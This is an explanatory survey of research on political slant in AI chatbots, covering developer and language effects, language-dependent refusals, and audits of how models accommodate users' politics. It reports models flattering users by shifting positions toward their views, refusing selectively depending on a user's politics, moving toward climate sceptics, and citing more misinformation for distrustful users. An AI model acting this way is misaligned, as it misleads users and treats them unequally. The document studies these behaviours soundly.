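Amayuelas and colleagues' results varied little between models, but none of their 14 topics concerned a particular government. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues chose a subject on which governments disagree much more. They asked 19 models, all since superseded, to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then read each of its descriptions in a new conversation and rated how positively the writer seemed to view the person.

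Both the language and the developer's region affected which political figures the models favoured. Chinese models writing in Chinese were less favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than American models writing in English, and more favourable to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. That comparison varies both language and developer, but regional differences also appeared when the researchers averaged over languages. Models from different developers in the same country differed too. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive values more than Grok did, and Alibaba's model was more internationally oriented than Baidu's.

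This is compatible with the small effect of model choice in the 16-language experiment. If a Chinese model wrote both the case for democracy and the case against it within limits that its government accepts, Amayuelas and colleagues would measure its neutral passages against those two cases and might find nothing unusual. Buyl and colleagues could detect such a difference between models, but they had each model grade its own descriptions, and models may differ in what they rate as positive.

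Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, concludes that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that De Bie draws a comparison with journalism, which liberal democracies keep free rather than require to be neutral. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that models from different places don't share a reference point.

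### Refusals that depend on the language

A chatbot may also answer a question in one language and refuse it in another. Urman and Makhortykh, in *The Silence of the LLMs*, asked early versions of ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard about Russian, Ukrainian and American politics in three languages. Bard consistently refused to answer Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin, even when the information was available through Google's search engine. Whatever Google's reasons, this left Russian speakers without answers on a subject the Russian government tries hard to control.

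Some refusals probably had a less political cause. *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023) tested how well chatbots could judge whether political statements were true. Bing Chat gave no answer to 14% of Russian prompts and 10% of Ukrainian ones, but nearly always answered English prompts. A wish to avoid offending the Russian government would not explain the Ukrainian figure. Weaker performance in both languages is a simpler explanation, especially since these figures include nonsensical replies as well as refusals.

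Current models rarely refuse requests about general political topics. Amayuelas and colleagues confirmed only 790 refusals, about 1% of their passages. Models declined to argue against a position 2.9 times as often as they declined to argue for one. The prompts didn't name any politicians, so the low rate doesn't show whether refusals about Putin still depend on the language.

### Party systems that don't fit an American scale

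Sweden has eight parties in parliament, and their positions don't always follow a left-right order. On introducing a third legal gender, the Left, Green and Centre parties were completely in favour, while the Social Democrats and three parties of the right were completely against. An auditor using an American scale would probably have placed the Social Democrats in favour.

To see where models stand among these parties, Bruinsma and colleagues combined their 107 propositions with 77 writing tasks, such as opinion pieces and speeches. They gave six models a neutral, a positive and a negative version of each prompt, which produced about 148,000 texts. A grading model scored each text from −2 (entirely against the proposition) to +2 (entirely in favour). The researchers then compared the texts from neutral prompts with the parties' positions on 97 of the propositions. These are some of the average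 distances, where smaller numbers mean closer agreement.

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Centre Party | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| GPT | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, though GPT and Grok only narrowly. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. In a similar American test, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because Sweden is generally further left. If so, a model could write the same things in both countries and count as left-leaning in the United States but centrist in Sweden. However, the two tests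 used different propositions, and the Swiss referendum study found that models can look left-wing or centrist within a single country, depending on the questions.

The scoring could also make models look close to the Social Democrats. The voter guides scored each party −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposition, never 0. A perfectly balanced model would score 0 on every proposition, which would put it between 1 and 2 points from every party and closest to the one with the mildest positions. All the distances in the table fall within that range. This possible bias matters most for GPT, which wrote mainly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 propositions.

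Grok's differences from the other five models are more informative, because all six received the same prompts. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged +1.22 and the others −0.03. On a third legal gender, Grok averaged −0.46 and the others +0.83. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok averaged +1.92 and the others +0.79. Grok was therefore more conservative whether that meant supporting or opposing the proposition.

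The other five models wrote in favour of both a third legal gender and the repeal of the existing reform. This is more likely because they tended to support whatever the prompt proposed than because of ideology, since a "neutral" prompt could ask for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. The researchers had not finished checking the grading model's scores by hand. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Moa Johansson, who connects Grok's positions with Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views.

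Indian politics is even harder to place on a single scale. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Western Politics*, showed six models pairs of sentences that were identical except for the party or leader they named, and asked which was more plausible. In the American results, the Democratic Party received 600 positive associations and the Republican Party 48. In India, the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) received both the most positive and the most negative associations, particularly on prompts with extreme claims. Averaging these into one score would make the models look indifferent to the BJP. The BJP probably leads on both counts because the training text mentions it more than its rivals, so models choose it whether the sentence is flattering or damning.

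### Who publishes openly

Japan's election in February 2026 showed that a model's recommendations can depend on which political text is easiest to find. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent five models 36,300 requests from invented voters in the week before the vote. Each voter asked which of 11 parties to support, and nearly all gave an opinion on one issue.

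When the voter gave no opinion, three of the models recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party in 41 to 50% of answers, and the other two refused more than half the time. When the voter opposed amending the constitution, the models became 37 to 98 percentage points more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, depending on the model. Two other left-wing parties were equally left-leaning on the issue, and a larger left-of-centre party was also running.

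Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to what AI models can read on the web. The Communist Party's site is fully open and includes a party newspaper, *Akahata*, which models often classify as independent news. Major Japanese newspapers block the software that AI companies use to read websites. The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Grok's two versions cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet they were the most likely to recommend the Communists in response to opposition to the constitutional amendment. The party's site was still among the three they cited most often, so it may have influenced them anyway.

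A source's slant can also change between countries. Letting Grok search X as well as the web moved its Japanese recommendations slightly toward smaller left-wing parties, although Americans often regard X as right-leaning. A developer that corrected for X's American reputation in every country would make Grok's answers in Japan less balanced.

### Which centre should a global default use?

A developer with users all over the world could aim for a world average, the centre of each user's country, or an answer that names the country it describes.

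A world average may not match the political centre of any country. If three countries have centres at −0.6, +0.3 and +0.9 on public health insurance, the average is +0.2, and people in all three will perceive some slant. The developer also has to decide how to weight the countries. Weighting by population gives China and India over a third of the total, while weighting countries equally makes Iceland count as much as India. Many questions have no worldwide opinion to average. For example, few people outside Sweden have a view on its Gender Recognition Act.

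Using each country's own political centre works much better in the healthcare example, because a British user would get an answer about the British debate. But the model has to know which country the user is in, and the user's language is a poor guide to that. A question in Spanish could come from any of the about 20 countries where Spanish is an official language, or from the United States.

Another objection is that a country's apparent centre may be a product of censorship. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 countries that each contain most speakers of one language. Commercial models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, so the researchers examined China in more detail. In a large public collection of training text, 1.64% of the Chinese documents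 closely matched material the state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

Waight and colleagues also further trained a small open model on Chinese news articles that the government had scripted. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The researchers say that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but that together they make it likely that state media affects models' answers. Developers can't easily filter out state media, because only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Opinion polls don't fully solve the problem either, because people who fear punishment may hide their views, and people who rarely hear criticism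 of their government may have little basis for a different view.

A national centre can also exclude a minority even where people speak freely. In 2023, Uganda's parliament voted almost unanimously for a law that allows the death penalty for some homosexual acts. A model that took the centre of opinion there as its default might present long prison sentences as the moderate position. A gay Ugandan who asked it about the law would get an answer that is neutral between factions of the majority but leaves out the views of the people the law punishes.

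A model can describe local opinion without adopting its midpoint if it names the country. Asked about Uganda's law on homosexuality, it would explain what the law says, report that the law has strong support, and set out the objections of gay Ugandans and human rights lawyers. Asked whether the government should pay for healthcare, it could explain that Americans are divided, while people in Britain mostly accept tax funding and argue about waiting times and private providers. It could then ask which country the user means. The country determines which laws and disputes belong in the answer, but it doesn't change the facts or justify leaving out dissenting views.

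Some disputes are between countries, so specifying one country's political centre isn't enough. Russia and Ukraine both claim Crimea, and the centrist positions in the two countries contradict each other. A model can state that Russia has controlled the peninsula since 2014 and that the UN General Assembly has affirmed Ukraine's borders, and it can describe each government's argument. Its account should be the same in Russian, Ukrainian and any other language.

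Developers could test for this by varying the country and the language separately. Answers about healthcare in Britain should contain the same facts and main arguments in all 16 languages in Amayuelas and colleagues' study. Answers in English about healthcare in Britain, Sweden and the United States should differ wherever the laws and debates differ. Passing both tests would require good information about each country, which is harder to get where newspapers block AI companies but political parties do not. Passing would also bring developers into conflict with some governments. China's content rules would almost certainly prevent a public chatbot there from setting out the case for ending one-party rule, so a developer would have to stay out of the market or offer a separate Chinese version.

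## How far do models already fit political answers to the user?

A separate Chinese version of a chatbot would be deliberate *customization*, or giving different answers to different users or communities. Models also customize political answers for people who live in the same country and speak the same language, often without being asked. Estimates of how much they do this vary widely. In scripted conversations about abortion, several models' answers to strong liberals and strong conservatives differed by more than a third of the scale. When people asked ChatGPT about the 2026 midterm elections from their own accounts, its memory of them moved the answers toward their party by less than 2% of the scale.

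### How a model learns a user's politics

Users can reveal their politics by stating an opinion ("abortion should be illegal") or an identity ("I'm a conservative"). A model given only the identity has to infer the user's position on an issue from a stereotype of conservatives.

Fu and colleagues tested these two cues, separately and together, on 13 models. They wrote prompts for 450 policy dilemmas, each with an invented news event that contained evidence for both sides, and asked the models to comment on the event. Some prompts included a profile of the user based on one of Pew's nine political types, some included a first-person argument for one side, and the rest had both cues or neither. Both cues together generally moved the answer by less than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if the profile alone moved it by 1 point and the argument alone by 2, the combination might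 move it by 2.5. This is probably because the cues overlap. If a prompt already contains the user's case against a regulation, adding that the user is conservative provides little new information.

The researchers also gave five of the models a political persona of their own in the system prompt. This changed the models' starting positions but had little effect on how far the user's cues moved them. A developer might therefore correct a slanted default answer with a system prompt and still have a model that fits its answers to the user's politics.

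A user's choice of words can also affect a model's answer. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the models supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models. The paired terms aren't exact synonyms, so some models may have been answering a slightly different question. But a user who has picked up a phrase from the news could get a different answer without holding the political views associated with it.

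Questions with a built-in political assumption, such as that immigration strains public services, shifted answers more than loaded terms did. Opposite assumptions moved answers an average of 1.14 points apart on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for loaded terms. Some of this could be a tendency to agree, because a model that agreed with every multiple-choice statement would appear to adopt the user's view whichever side the user took. That can't be the whole explanation, since assumptions also strongly affected free-text answers. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues described the user instead, stated ideology affected answers far more than race, gender, age or education.

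Memory lets a model use cues from earlier conversations. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether a user's political views affect ChatGPT's later answers on other subjects. They told ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, an invented user's opinions on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes, and asked about other subjects in new chats. More answers mentioned "economy" and "local" for the user with Republican views, and more mentioned "democracy" and "global" for the user with Democratic views. The study was small, with one account per invented user, so it is better evidence that political views can affect later answers than of how often they do.

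ChatGPT was also unpredictable in what it remembered. It sometimes saved nothing even after the researchers had repeated their statements up to ten times. It saved one user's view on abortion after eight prompts about it, but then saved the same user's views on diversity programmes and guns at the first mention.

Even with memory turned off, a chatbot often has access to the user's full name and approximate location, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project, which is based at Princeton University. These are weak cues to the user's politics. A model that treated every Texas voter as a Trump supporter would have been wrong about more than four in ten of them in 2024.

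### An experiment that counts refusals

A model can also treat users differently by answering some and refusing others. Most audits miss this because they discard refusals or score them as neutral. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) treated refusal as a separate outcome in a preregistered experiment with 7,500 conversations.

The six systems were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Google's open-weight Gemma 4. Each conversation began with seven scripted messages in which a user greeted the system, explained why a topic was on their mind, gave their views and thanked it. The scripts differed only in the user's views, which were randomly assigned. On abortion, these ranged from wanting a total ban to wanting no legal limits. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. In other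 conversations, the user asked the question without revealing anything first. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for every combination of system, topic and user.

The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, whether Nazism was evil, and whether pineapple belongs on pizza. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 graded every answer. They first checked whether the system had taken a position and, if it had, scored the position from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 meant illegal in all cases and 10 meant legal in all cases.

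Timoneda distinguishes five policies, according to whom a system gives a position and whether that position depends on the user.

| Policy | Who gets a position | Does the position depend on the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | Most users | No |
| Engager | Most users | Yes |
| Selective abstainer | Some users, depending on their views | It may or may not |
| Conditional engager | Few users | Yes |
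| Abstainer | Few users or none | No |

An average score can't distinguish between a system that always refuses, one that always recommends a compromise, and one that gives liberals a 9 and conservatives a 1. All three would average 5 if the auditor scored refusals as 5.

"Refusal" is used broadly here to include answers that set out both sides without endorsing either. Anthropic asks for such answers on contested questions in its constitution, and Stray and colleagues' participants approved of them most evenly. A high refusal rate on abortion is therefore often a sign of neutrality. The rate is worrying when it depends on the user's politics.

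### Abortion and Catalan independence

This table shows how the systems treated the users with the strongest views on abortion, over all three requests for an answer.

| System | Strong liberals given a position | Average position | Strong conservatives given a position | Average position | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 90% | 8.4 | 76% | 4.8 | Engager |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 8.2 | 16% | 0.1 | Conditional engager |
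| Mistral | 31% | 8.4 | 9% | 6.7 | Conditional engager |
| Grok | 24% | 4.1 | 14% | 0.1 | Conditional engager |
| Claude | 5% | Too few to compare | 35% | Too few to compare | Selective abstainer |
| Gemma | 0% | None | 0% | None | Abstainer |

GPT told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. Timoneda sees this as unequal treatment because only the liberals got an answer close to their own view. But GPT's answers to users who had revealed nothing about their politics averaged 6.8, on a scale where higher scores are more liberal. From that liberal-leaning default, its answers moved a similar distance toward each group, about 1.6 points for the liberals and 2.0 for the conservatives.

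The main asymmetry in Claude's answers was how often it took a position, which it did in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. The positions varied, and some of the strong conservatives got a liberal answer. Anthropic's paired prompts wouldn't reveal this asymmetry, because they vary the request and not the user. A user can't detect it either without comparing conversations with someone of different politics.

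Because most systems rarely took a position, the averages could reflect which conversations got an answer. Timoneda checked this by discarding the extra answers from whichever group got more, first from the top of the scale and then from the bottom. DeepSeek's gap between strong liberals and strong conservatives remained at least 7.8 points. Claude's could have been anywhere from −0.4 to 4.6, so the experiment doesn't establish that its positions followed the user's politics.

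Some systems took sides before the user asked anything. DeepSeek's replies to the user's final summary of their views averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals, although it later declined most direct questions. Claude's replies to strong conservatives' summaries averaged 3.0, but this is not clearly accommodation, because those users wanted a ban with no exceptions and every reply argued for exceptions such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. An argument for a ban with narrow exceptions counts as restrictive under the scoring rules, even when it opposes the user's view.

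A system's policy on one contested issue doesn't reliably predict its policy on another. On Catalan independence, Claude refused almost everyone. DeepSeek took a position in about two-thirds of its answers, and its positions averaged 1.7 for strong supporters of Spanish unity and 9.8 for strong supporters of independence. Grok gave a position to 56% of the strong unionists and 5% of the strong separatists.

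The grading is good enough to establish the large differences, but not the exact figures. The two graders agreed 94% of the time on whether an answer took a position, and the main results held with either grader alone. The check against human scoring was weaker because it used 700 answers about abortion from an older GPT model that never argued for restrictions, so it can't show how well the graders score conservative answers.

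### Pizza, climate change and Nazism

Every system readily agreed with users about pineapple on pizza. Timoneda concludes that the systems can follow a user's views and that their restraint on politics is a choice. The evidence clearly supports the first claim, but the restraint could be either a deliberate rule or a by-product of training on cautious answers about politics.

On climate change, four of the six systems gave nearly the same answer to people who called it a hoax and people who called it a crisis. When Gemma took a position, it also stayed close to the scientific consensus, but it took one in only 52 to 58% of its answers to sceptics and at least 96% of its answers to everyone else.

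Grok shifted the substance of its answers toward the views of climate sceptics. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, its answers averaged 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing and 6.8 for strong sceptics. Only part of that drop is accommodation, because answers to users who firmly accepted the science also averaged lower, at 8.4. The gap of about 1.6 points between the two groups with stated views is a better estimate of the effect of the user's position. Roughly a quarter of Grok's answers to sceptics agreed outright that warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. In a later test about vaccine safety, scored by GPT-5.5 alone, Grok again moved furthest toward sceptics.

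None of the systems softened its condemnation of Nazism for a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. The graders at first gave some one-word answers low scores because they saw "Yes" without the question. After Timoneda rescored those answers in context, every system averaged at least 9.6 out of 10 with that user.

### Carry-over to guns, and a change between releases

After the questions about abortion, the user raised a new subject by asking whether people should have free access to guns. Only Grok's answers varied with the user's views on abortion. When Grok took a position, 35% of its answers to strong opponents of abortion were just "Yes", compared with 6% of its answers to undecided users and none of its answers to supporters of legal abortion.

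The 35% is only 16 of 46 answers, and the result depends on which model scored them. GPT-5.5 scored a bare "Yes" as support for unrestricted access, while Claude scored both "Yes" and "No" as neutral. With Claude's scores alone, the effect was not statistically significant. Counting the "Yes" answers avoids this problem. The test also made carry-over likely, because the user had just asked each system to place them on a scale from conservative to liberal.

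Timoneda ran the same abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before the main experiment. When Grok 3 took a position, it followed users on both sides, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 averaged 4.4 and 3.6 for the same groups, and 0.8 for strong conservatives. It still agreed with strong conservatives but no longer with strong liberals. With refusals scored as 5, the overall average was 5.1 for Grok 3 and 4.7 for Grok 4.3, so an audit that reported only the average would have shown little change. The comparison rests on few answers and a single grader, and it can't show whether xAI intended the change.

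### ChatGPT in people's own accounts

The Algorithms+Elections Project's pre-election audit also tested customization with real users. Its 160 participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. They told the researchers their party, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then used each participant's own account to ask ChatGPT about candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote.

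The extension asked every question twice with memory on and twice with memory off, because ChatGPT's answers vary by chance. For example, on a scale from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), one user's answers might score +1 and +0.5 with memory, and 0 and −0.5 without it. The gap between an answer with memory and an answer without it averages 1 across the four possible pairs. But the two answers within each setting also differ by 0.5, which memory can't have caused. Subtracting that difference leaves 0.5 as the estimated effect of memory.

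Two AI graders scored the four answers together, without knowing which ones used memory. Across all users and questions, memory added 0.12 standard deviations to the difference in slant between answers, counting changes in either direction. That is about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers also moved toward the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or slightly less than 0.1 points. The effect was greatest for questions about the news.

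These effects are small, and the researchers say the numbers are preliminary and may change. Most of the difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, but sources and tone did not differ substantially. The only two answers that recommended a candidate both came with memory on, which would happen a quarter of the time even if memory made no difference.

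### Why scripted tests find much larger effects

GPT's answers on abortion differed by 3.6 points out of 10 between strong liberals and strong conservatives. If memory moved Democrats' and Republicans' answers apart by 0.10 standard deviations each, the gap would be less than 0.2 points on a scale 6 points long. The scales measure different things, but that alone can't explain why the first gap is so much larger.

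The scripts gave much stronger cues than an ordinary user's history might. A strong conservative in the scripts told the system that abortion was murder just before asking about it, much as the auditors in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment announced their party in the question. ChatGPT's memory of an ordinary user may contain recipes and work emails but nothing about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* points out that few users ever raise any given political topic.

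An average across users can also hide large effects on a few of them. If memory shifted the answers given to one user in ten by one standard deviation and had no effect on the others, the average shift would be 0.10 standard deviations. The Princeton researchers haven't yet published a breakdown that would show whether this happened.

Scripted users also pushed for an opinion. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek took a position in 19% of its answers to the initial question and in at least 95% after the user pressed it. The Princeton questions were mostly requests for information, such as where Ohio's Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption, and ChatGPT could answer them without taking a side.

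Leaving out refusals makes the scripted effects look larger still. Without them, DeepSeek's position on abortion moved 1.53 points per step on the five-step scale of users' views, but it moved only 0.36 when Timoneda scored refusals as 5. The larger number describes only the minority of users who got a position, so the smaller one is closer to what a typical user would experience. GPT seldom refused, so its figure fell only from 0.79 to 0.70.

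The field audit may also understate total customization. It measured only what memory adds, but ChatGPT could still use a person's name, location and choice of words with memory off. The extension also sent questions the researchers had written, which removed the loaded words a user might have chosen.

### Useful relevance and political accommodation

Some differences between the answers users get are helpful. A soybean farmer who asks how tariffs have affected the country may want to know about soybean exports, while a car worker may care more about the price of steel. Both answers can be accurate and fair even if they have few facts in common. The differences become accommodation if the model's answer on whether the tariffs are working depends on how the farmer votes.

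Researchers could separate the two by varying occupation and party independently. The examples should change with the user's occupation, but the assessment of the tariffs should stay the same whichever party the user supports. The Princeton audit couldn't do this because it used real people, whose memories combine their politics with their jobs, home towns and worries. Some of the shift toward users' parties may have come from relevant details that happened to favour one side.

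Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, ran a more controlled test. He gave six models short invented memories about the user, asked questions about the midterms, and supplied the same search results every time. Across 3,000 trials, a memory that the user preferred a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources in the answer. That is close to doing what the user asked. A memory that the user was a Republican also moved citations to the right, even though it contained no request about sources. A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media did the same, and made models 6.3 points more likely to cite sources that presented misinformation or conspiracy theories. Relevance can't justify that increase, because distrust of large news organisations is a reason to show someone better evidence.

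A shift toward the user's party can sometimes make an answer more balanced. In one example from the Algorithms+Elections Project, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to vote for. The answer scored −1.5, which leans Democratic, without memory and 0 with it. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the answer scored 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the version with memory recommended voting for the Democrat. Memory moved both answers toward the user's party, but only the Michigan answer became more slanted. If the Ohio answer that scored 0 was the fairer one, a Democrat who asked the same question should have received it too.

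## Should each community get its own default?

ChatGPT's memory moved answers in Ohio and Michigan toward each user's party, although OpenAI may not have intended this. A developer could also customize answers on purpose, giving each community a default that it perceives as neutral. Whether this is a good idea depends on who sets each default and whether users know that other people get a different one.

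### Five designs

| Design | Who decides the viewpoint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One shared default | The developer, for everyone | OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT |
| Selected viewpoint | The user | A user tells a chatbot to answer as a conservative would |
| Inferred personalization | The model, from what it knows about the user | ChatGPT with memory on |
| Official version | A government or institution, often with a developer | ChatGPT for students in Estonia |
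| Openly political model | The company that sells it | Gab's Arya |

OpenAI has promised a shared default in the products it offers directly to consumers. According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localization may affect the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". In March 2026 OpenAI cited a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. Both statements predate the October reorganisation of the Model Spec. But Schaul reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company would make the default as neutral as possible, but that the solution was personalization, because "neutral" means different things to different people.

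Users can already select a viewpoint by typing an instruction. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes a prototype he built to make that choice more obvious. The app first gives a neutral answer, using guidance he drew from the system prompts of three major chatbots, then offers a menu of ideological perspectives on the same question. Hall, who consults for Meta, presents it as a rough experiment.

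Official versions differ widely in purpose. OpenAI's Estonian pilot adapts ChatGPT to the local curriculum and teaching methods. South Korea plans to launch a government-led AI service on December 15, 2026, that includes a chatbot for help with taxes and other government business, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). The government wants to rely less on foreign platforms. About half of the country's 51 million people used generative AI apps in February, and nearly 23 million used ChatGPT, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (2026).

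The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has a more political aim. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported in February that OpenAI was working with the Emirati company G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line.

### Do partisan chatbots deliver what they advertise?

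Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its AI model, Arya, with "Christian values and conservative principles". The campaign group FCAS quotes an email in which Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, told users that Arya was the only model to land consistently in the right-wing part of the political compass.

When Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, Arya was the most conservative. It rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or didn't answer. But Arya's answers were inconsistent, varying on 42.5% of the questions when Brookings asked each one three times.

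The Washington Post's test produced nearly the opposite result. Half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Schaul reports that Arya made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

The results may differ because of how the tests were run. Brookings typed multiple-choice questions into Arya's chat window, while the Post used the API with its own system prompt and asked for answers of no more than 30 words. If much of Arya's conservatism comes from instructions that Gab adds in its app, the Post's test would have missed it. Gab may also have changed the model between the two tests. Either way, a customer can't predict much about a model's answers from the label "conservative".

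Another difficulty is that a chatbot's sources may not reflect the slant of its answers. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on the AI search engine Perplexity. In the Brookings test, it cited the same handful of conservative outlets whatever the question, but its answers scored left of centre on both quizzes. Many of the citations had little to do with the question, so a reader who judged the answers by their sources would have thought them more conservative than they were.

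Some companies market partisan chatbots as unbiased. An opinion piece in The New Republic cites George AI, a chatbot from the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, who says an "electric fence" keeps out contamination. The case for letting openly political models compete depends largely on customers knowingly choosing a viewpoint, and a customer who believes such marketing hasn't done that.

### The case for customization

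Researchers still use three terms that Taylor Sorensen and colleagues introduced in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). An *Overton-pluralistic* model sets out all the reasonable views in one answer. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each view as often as some population holds it, so if 60% of the public favoured photo ID, 60% of the model's answers would support it. A *steerably pluralistic* model adopts a particular perspective when someone tells it to. Customization relies on steerability, but the term doesn't specify whether the user, the developer or a government does the steering.

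*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on everyone's pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct, and the 40% never get the caveats they prefer. When opinions form separate clusters, the average can fall in the gap between them, where few people are. If the communities are at −0.4 and +0.4 on voter ID, an answer at 0 falls in that gap.

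Gârbacea supports this argument with Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule can combine people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking and always meet a few reasonable conditions. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem doesn't formally apply to model training, because training uses numerical rewards instead of rankings. But it supports the weaker claim that every method of pooling preferences involves a value judgement, as in the earlier choice between the midpoint, median and weighted mean.

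A shared default may also make people's opinions more alike. Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Some of those writers may have become more thoughtful, but others may have had a view and let the model remove it. A balanced default could make this worse, because it gives everyone the same arguments in the same noncommittal tone.

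Customization could also limit the power of a single company. If one developer sets the default for most of a country's chatbot users, a small change in training can alter what millions of people read about an election. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It says that training models to choose which instructions to obey, based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, would put it in the position of adjudicating morality. Competing models and user-selected viewpoints spread this power. Official versions do so only if someone other than the dominant developer builds them. OpenAI, for example, would still do the technical work on a version for the UAE and could withdraw it.

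Self-government is a separate reason to give countries their own defaults. Few countries can build a leading model, and OpenAI reports that governments want to help shape the systems their citizens use instead of receiving a translated American product. Estonian voters can remove a government whose curriculum they dislike, so it seems reasonable for that government to decide how a school chatbot teaches history. The argument is much weaker for the UAE, where residents can't vote the monarchy out.

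Gârbacea makes the stronger claim that personalization is a *Pareto improvement*, meaning that it helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. This is plausible for style. If a chatbot explains tariffs to an economist with equations and to a teenager with examples, neither is worse off. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15 to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as writing headlines in a particular author's style, where the goal is to match the user. But political answers affect people outside the conversation. If tailored answers make a million voters more confident in a mistaken belief about voter fraud, the laws those voters help to pass will apply to everyone.

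### The case against it

A community default treats people as typical members of their community, so a conservative in a liberal city would get the liberal answer. Personalization based on inferences about each user can draw on more details, but it still involves guessing. In one of Hall's examples, a user who cares about trans inclusion asks whether to restrict gender-affirming care for minors. A model that tailored its answer might make the best case against restrictions and omit the more cautious guidelines that several European countries have adopted. The user could find the answer convincing and still be unprepared to discuss the subject with someone who disagrees.

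People in power can also take control of an official version. The chatbot on America.gov, which the Trump administration launched on September 29, 2026, at first contradicted the president by saying that federal assessments had found no fraud in the 2020 election on a scale that changed the outcome. A day later it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

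It is unclear whether officials changed the chatbot's settings. It still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever, so any interference was far from complete. But a government can withhold information without making its chatbot lie. If the chatbot answers questions about inflation but declines those about an election the president lost, voters get less information on the subject where an official answer would be most embarrassing.

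The UAE project carries a greater risk of capture, because those who would benefit from a favourable chatbot have influence over its development. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. Albergotti also reports that an investment vehicle backed by G42 bought shares in OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI forbids any use of its models for persecution or for undermining participation in civic life, including in versions for governments. But its promise not to change the balance of facts covers products it offers directly to consumers, which might not include a version for government employees.

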